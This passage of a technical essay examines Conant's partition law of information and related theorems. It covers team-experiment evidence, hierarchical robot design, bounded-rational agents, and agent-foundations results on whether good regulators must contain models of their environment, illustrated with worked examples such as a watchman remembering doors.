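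In the model, the subordinates in the hierarchy had the highest minimum F. Jin and Levis therefore predicted that accuracy would collapse sooner in the hierarchy as time ran short. On average, it collapsed when teams had 62.49 seconds in the hierarchy and 58.55 seconds in the parallel arrangement, and they count the prediction as confirmed. But the thresholds varied widely between teams, with standard deviations of 10 and 17 seconds. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 seconds, which is larger than the difference. Comparing each team's thresholds in the two arrangements could give a more precise estimate, but Jin and Levis compare only the averages.

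Their second prediction comes closer to Conant's idea of competition. They expected people under pressure to stop communicating to protect their own sectors, and the team's accuracy to collapse at the same moment. They measured pressure as the fraction of the available time that a team used. In the hierarchy, communication and accuracy both dropped sharply at 0.89, as predicted. In the parallel arrangement, accuracy dropped at 0.89 and communication at 0.94, so the prediction failed.

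A higher fraction means more pressure, so on Jin and Levis's figures accuracy dropped before communication. That order fits poorly with one of their explanations for the failure, that teams could cut communication without much harm because it matters for only a few of the aircraft in the parallel arrangement. Another of their explanations, that some teams coped by dealing with fewer aircraft, fits better.

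Even the result for the hierarchy is only indirect evidence about the partition law, because the number of messages is not the coordination term. The number of messages two people exchange doesn't show how closely they agree. Neither study by Jin and Levis changed throughput, blockage, coordination and noise separately. To find out whether these four share one pool of capacity, an experimenter would have to raise one, for example noise, by making people vary their procedure at random, and see whether the others fall.

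### A law for robots

*Information theoretic modeling of intelligent robotic systems, Part II* (Valavanis and Saridis, 1987) describes a robot with three levels. The organization level plans a task, the coordination level divides it among subsystems such as vision and movement, and the execution level runs the hardware. The paper derives a generalized partition law for the lower two levels, with terms for noise, internal control procedures, feedback from execution to coordination, and exchanges with memory. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic modeling of intelligent robotic systems* (Valavanis and Saridis, 1988), extends the law to all three levels and the connections between them.

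The algebra behind the original law can easily make room for a term such as memory. Let M be the contents of the robot's memory before a command E arrives. Then

H(S|E) = I(M;S|E) + H(S|E,M)

The left side is what Conant would call noise. The first term on the right is the part that memory explains, and the second is the noise that remains. Suppose a robot has put a wrench in one of two drawers, with equal probability, and someone tells it to fetch the wrench. For an observer who knows only the command, the robot's choice of drawer contains 1 bit of noise, and the robot's memory explains all of it. Extra terms like these make the equation more informative, but it is still an identity and adds no limit on capacity.

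In *Architectures for Intelligent Machines*, Saridis describes a robot with these three levels, built at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute for assembly work in space. He kept the levels but redesigned how they worked, for reasons of efficiency and experience. A neural network at the top level now combines basic actions into a plan, choosing the sequence with the lowest entropy and keeping the next-best one in case the first fails. At the level below, a dispatcher passes commands between the subsystems.

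The robot shows that someone can build a machine on this plan. It does not test the generalized law, because a robot that worked badly would also satisfy the identity. A test would have to use the law to predict something that could turn out false, such as which combination of tasks will overload the robot.

The design does address one real capacity limit. The planner might be on Earth while the robot is in orbit, and sending all the robot's data between them could clog the channel. Saridis therefore keeps the data near the hardware and sends only short messages over the long link. This resembles Conant's argument for hierarchy, in which most coordination happens within groups. But this limit applies to a single channel, and engineers can measure it without adding up the entropies of all the robot's variables.

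### Charging each unit for its information

Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, also place limits on the parts of a system, but measure something else. Each decision-making unit starts with a habit, a set of probabilities for its possible actions. When it sees the state of the world, it shifts those probabilities, and the size of the shift, measured in bits, is its cost. If the unit has the best possible habit, the average cost equals the mutual information between the state and the action. The system then maximizes

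average payoff − the sum over units of (price × information processed)

where the price can differ from unit to unit and reflects how limited each one is.

Randomness therefore uses no capacity, whereas in the partition law it adds to F. Suppose there are four equally likely states, each with its own correct action, and a single unit can process only 1 bit. It can be right at most half the time if it acts deterministically, but about 81% of the time if it gives the correct action with that probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong ones at random. This randomizing unit processes only 1 bit about the state, but its action has an entropy of 2 bits, so a limit of 1 bit on F would rule it out.

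Two layers of units can do better still. A coordinator uses its 1 bit to tell whether the state is in the first pair or the second, then passes the case to one of two specialists. Each specialist chooses between only two actions, so 1 bit is enough, and the system is always right. Gottwald and Braun calculate the best arrangements for a wide range of tasks and limits, and find that hierarchies with specialists below and coordinators above generally outperform other structures. The division between managers and workers comes out of their optimization, whereas many earlier models of organizations assumed it. This result applies only to systems in which information flows in one direction, from the state of the world to the final action.

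Conant favored hierarchy because it could reduce the total amount of coordination, but in the four-state example it increases coordination. A single unit that always acts correctly has an F of 2 bits, all of it in the action. Adding a coordinator raises F to 3 bits, because the coordinator's choice adds 1 bit of coordination. A designer with a limit on total F would therefore choose the single unit, while a designer whose units can each handle only 1 bit would need the hierarchy.

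## Agents that model their environment

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what makes something an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals. It asks, among other things, whether anything that reliably steers outcomes must contain a model of its surroundings. Researchers in the field often discuss Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, published as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Direct uses of the partition law are hard to find in this field, although a systems science anthology reprinted Conant's *Laws of Information Which Govern Systems* in 1991. The law is still relevant because these researchers also measure the information that a disturbance D, a response R and an outcome Z share.

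### A memory that has to be a model

The 1970 theorem assumes that the regulator observes the disturbance perfectly, and even a bare list of responses counts as a model under its definition. Wentworth fixed both problems in two steps.

First, he gave the regulator only an observation O, which may leave D uncertain. He also measured success by expected utility, the average score of the outcomes, instead of low entropy. For each observation o, the regulator should pick the response r with the highest value of

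Σ P(d|o) × (average utility when r meets d)

where the sum runs over all disturbances d. The observation affects this sum only through P(d|o), the probabilities of the disturbances given o. Suppose a red sky and a falling barometer each mean a 30% chance of frost. A gardener with seedlings to protect faces the same choice in both cases, so responding differently would be pointless variation. The best regulator without such variation therefore behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities and then forgotten the observation. It need not actually work them out. A gardener who follows a fixed rule, learned from a neighbor, to cover the seedlings in both cases does just as well.

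Wentworth's second step puts the model inside the regulator. The regulator receives O but stores only a memory, M. It is then given a task and must respond using only M and the task. Wentworth assumes that the regulator does every task as well as possible, and that M holds as little information as this allows. He also assumes that the tasks are varied enough that, whenever two observations give different probabilities for D, at least one task calls for different responses to them. Two observations therefore produce different memories exactly when they give different probabilities for D.

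The proof has two parts. If two observations gave different probabilities but left the same memory, the regulator would respond to both in the same way in the task that requires different responses, so at least one response would be wrong. If they gave the same probabilities but left different memories, M would hold more information than necessary.

For example, a watchman sees a thief leave a building by one of four equally likely doors, and also notices whether it is raining. The next day a detective will name one of the doors and ask whether the thief used it. The watchman can't tell which door she will name, so he has to remember the one the thief used, which takes 2 bits. He can forget the rain. If he knew she would ask only whether the door faced east, as two of the four do, he would need only 1 bit, which would not identify the door.

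M is a model only in a limited sense. It may be an arbitrary code, such as a number from 1 to 4, that means nothing without the rest of the regulator. The theorem also requires perfect performance and doesn't quantify how much of a model a nearly perfect regulator needs.

This bottleneck resembles the capacity limit that Conant's argument requires, but it applies to the information in the memory, not to the total rate F. The watchman could write down the number of the door, or draw four boxes, one per door, and mark each yes or no. Both records hold 2 bits, so both satisfy the bottleneck equally. But each box has an entropy of about 0.8 bits on its own. The four boxes therefore add 3.2 bits to F, of which 1.2 are coordination, so a limit on F would favor writing the number.

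A limit on F also wouldn't make the watchman remember anything. He could meet any limit by forgetting the door and always answering no, which brings F to zero. The bottleneck produces a model only because Wentworth also requires the best possible answers.

### Steady outcomes and the thermostat

Wentworth was not sure whether his first result also holds when success means low entropy. Unlike a regulator that maximizes expected utility, one that minimizes entropy can't treat each observation separately. If a regulator always produces outcome 0 after one observation and outcome 1 after another, the outcome is certain given the observation, but its overall entropy can be one bit.

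In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Alfred Harwood proved that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible H(Z) and has no unnecessary complexity, its response depends only on the probabilities of D given its observation. The proof holds even if chance affects the outcome after the regulator responds.

The proof extends the 1970 argument, which relies on the concavity of entropy. A regulator that sometimes gives response r₁ and sometimes r₂ to the same observation mixes the two distributions of Z that it would get by always giving one or the other. It could do better by not mixing, unless the two distributions are the same, in which case mixing is unnecessary. The argument also covers two observations that give the same probabilities for D, since treating them differently amounts to mixing responses to a single observation.

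Harwood stresses that his theorem and Wentworth's first result concern behavior, not internal structure. He also concedes that in some settings a good regulator may respond the same way to every observation.

In the comments on Harwood's post, a critic objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modeling or learning anything. The critic also noted that a thermostat can hold a room steady at the wrong temperature. Harwood replied that the theorem is a toy model, and that he is interested in what it may reveal about agents, not in building better thermostats. He also argued that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A room whose temperature is equally likely to be anything from −25°C to 75°C has the right average, but a good thermostat keeps the temperature within a much narrower range.

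This reply answers the point about targets better than the point about models. A simple thermostat does fit the theorem if D is the temperature now and Z is the temperature a minute later. Its response is then a fixed function of what it observes, which is all the theorem requires, yet it contains nothing most people would call a model. The objection is therefore a strong one against the title of the 1970 paper, but it doesn't affect the mathematics.

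### How many bits steering takes

Even a regulator without a model may need information. In 2004 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound on how much:

H(D) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(D;R)

Here D is the state of the environment before the response and Z is its state afterwards, so the left side is the uncertainty the regulator removes. A blind regulator is one whose response is independent of D. B is the most uncertainty any blind regulator could remove, starting from any distribution of D.

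*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, sets out the argument. Consider only the occasions on which the regulator gives a particular response r. On those occasions it does exactly what a blind regulator that always gave r would do, so it removes at most B bits. Averaging over all responses gives

H(D|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ B

The bound follows because H(Z) is at least H(Z|R), and H(D) is H(D|R) + I(D;R).

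The law of requisite variety is a special case. Under Ashby's one-to-one condition, a blind regulator that always gives the same response leaves the entropy unchanged, and one that varies its response at random can't lower it, so B is zero and the bound becomes H(Z) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R).

In other environments B is larger, and the bound can be loose. In one example from *Proof Explained*, D is a random string of five bits and the regulator tries to guess it. A correct guess turns the string into 00000, and a wrong guess leaves it unchanged. B is 1 bit here. A regulator that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. This removes 2.17 bits, so the bound implies that the regulator has at least 1.17 bits of information about D, though it actually has 4. Testing the same regulator only on strings that end in 1 raises the bound to 3 bits.

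It matters that B covers every starting distribution. Suppose that a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000. B is then zero, because a blind regulator can at best leave the entropy unchanged. If D is one of two equally likely strings, the best blind regulator is wrong half the time, which leaves H(Z) at about 3.5 bits. A regulator with 1 bit of information always guesses right and brings H(Z) to zero, an improvement of about 3.5 bits. This doesn't violate the bound, which limits the reduction from H(D), here 1 bit, and not the advantage over a blind regulator facing the same D.

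Wentworth found a much larger advantage using a different measure, how much information an agent can write into an outcome. He had conjectured that observing n bits could raise this channel capacity by at most n bits. His counterexample is a channel that delivers a million-bit message only if the sender also enters the right 50-bit password, and otherwise delivers a blank. A sender who guesses the password transmits about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average, while one who knows it transmits the full million. Observing the 50-bit password therefore raises capacity by about a million bits.

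This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, whose bound concerns how predictable the outcome is, not how many outcomes an agent can choose among. Anyone can make this channel's outcome perfectly predictable by sending a blank message, which comes out blank whether or not the password is right. If D is the password, a blind sender can remove all 50 bits of uncertainty, so B is 50 and the bound rules out nothing.

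The bound has a similar gap when the most predictable outcome is a bad one. In 2026 a research fellow at Dovetail Research, an agent foundations group, measured success by closeness to a goal distribution, the probabilities that the outcomes should ideally have, instead of by low entropy. In one example, it rains half the time. An agent succeeds by going out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather, and staying at home counts as failure. An agent that always stays at home makes the outcome certain, which removes the full bit of uncertainty without any knowledge of the weather. B is therefore at least 1 bit, and the Touchette–Lloyd bound can't show that an agent has any information about the weather, even if it always succeeds.

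Under the new measure, staying at home is the worst policy. The best blind agent goes out and tosses a coin to decide about the umbrella. It succeeds half the time, for a loss of −log₂ ½, or 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds has no loss, and the new theorem implies that it must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. For imperfect agents, a correction term weakens the bound, but in this example an agent that succeeds 99% of the time still needs at least 0.92 bits.

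### Knowing how the world works

These bounds concern information about the state of the environment, but a model in the ordinary sense also covers how the environment responds to actions. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The model can be extracted from the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and it must be more accurate if the agent is to perform better or achieve more complex goals. As in Wentworth's second theorem, the agent needs a model because it must handle a wide range of tasks.

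In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent whose only goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The environment has n states and offers m actions in each, and every action leads to each state with some unknown probability. All possible sets of probabilities are equally likely at first. The reward depends on the state and is not the same in every state. They prove that learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

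The proof uses a symmetry. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment in which one policy is best into one in which another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore reduces the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ.

With three states and two actions, this comes to 3 bits, the most that a list of three two-way choices can hold. Fully describing the environment takes 12 separate probabilities, so an agent with one goal can be optimal while its policy reveals very little about it. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how the agent stores this information, and a list of actions would be enough.

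### Models that depend on an observer

Virgo and colleagues consider a regulator to have a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as having one. They start with a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. A system is a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay in good states forever. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer lists the environmental states that can accompany it while regulation continues, and interprets the regulator as "believing" that the environment is in one of them. For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is between 19°C and 22°C, the observer can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is in that range whenever the heater is on.

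Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive, like those of a reasoner who may forget things but never draws a false conclusion. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, even a doorstop, which has one internal state and one belief that never changes. They call the doorstop's model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective who gradually eliminates suspects. This answers the thermostat objection, but the model depends partly on the observer, so its existence is weak evidence about what is inside the regulator. Virgo and colleagues also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model.

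Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, replaces entropy with description length, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given record of outcomes. This measure applies to a single record and needs no probabilities for the disturbances. A regulator is good if the record is shorter to describe when the regulator is on than when it is off, and the gap is the number of bits saved. Ruffini treats the world and the regulator as programs too, and proves that the probability of any particular pair, given the record, is at most

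constant × 2^(shared information − gap)

Ruffini concludes that when the gap is large, the regulator is very unlikely to share little information with the world. Shared information here means the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves in describing the world. On this account, an on/off thermostat contains a very compressed model of the room.

That conclusion seems too strong. Suppose a machine emits a long random signal unless someone holds down a switch. A regulator that always holds it down produces an enormous gap, but its program is too short to share more than a few bits with anything. The theorem assigns this pair a low probability only because its starting assumptions favor short programs, which doesn't help someone dealing with this particular machine. The problem is that Ruffini compares the regulator with no regulator, while Touchette and Lloyd compare it with the best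 blind one, which would also hold down the switch.

The gap is also hard to measure, because no program can compute the shortest description of every record. Ruffini suggests using ordinary compression software, which gives an upper limit on each description length. The difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true gap.

In *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) try to adapt the 1970 theorem to AI systems with world models, which are compressed representations of their environment. They describe good regulation as a one-to-one match between the states of the regulator and those of the system, and argue that uneven or unfamiliar inputs challenge this view. In one example, information arrives in bursts of unpredictable size, like avalanches on a sandpile, and the regulator recovers only if enough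 time passes between them. Such inputs are a real difficulty for learning systems, but a one-to-one match is a stronger condition than any in the 1970 proof, which allows a regulator to respond to many disturbances in the same way.

### What the partition law could add

The bounds on I(D;R) concern only the information that reaches the regulator's response. The partition law could describe what happens inside the regulator. In the watchman example, the door is the input, the watchman's memory makes up the internal variables, and his answer is the output. The table compares three watchmen who all correctly answer the detective's question of whether the door faced east.

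| What the watchman recorded | F | Throughput | Blockage | Coordination | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only whether the door faced east | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the number of the door | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes or no for each door | 4.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0 |

The 1 bit of blockage in the last two rows is information that the watchman kept for questions the detective didn't ask. Blockage can therefore measure how much an agent knows beyond what its current task requires. The extra coordination in the last row comes from the redundancy of the four boxes.

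The law can't show that an agent uses what it has stored. The four parts would be the same if the watchman never consulted the number he wrote down and took his answer from a separate sensor on the east side. Agreement between two parts of a system doesn't show that one affects the other, so someone has to change the record and see whether the answers change too.
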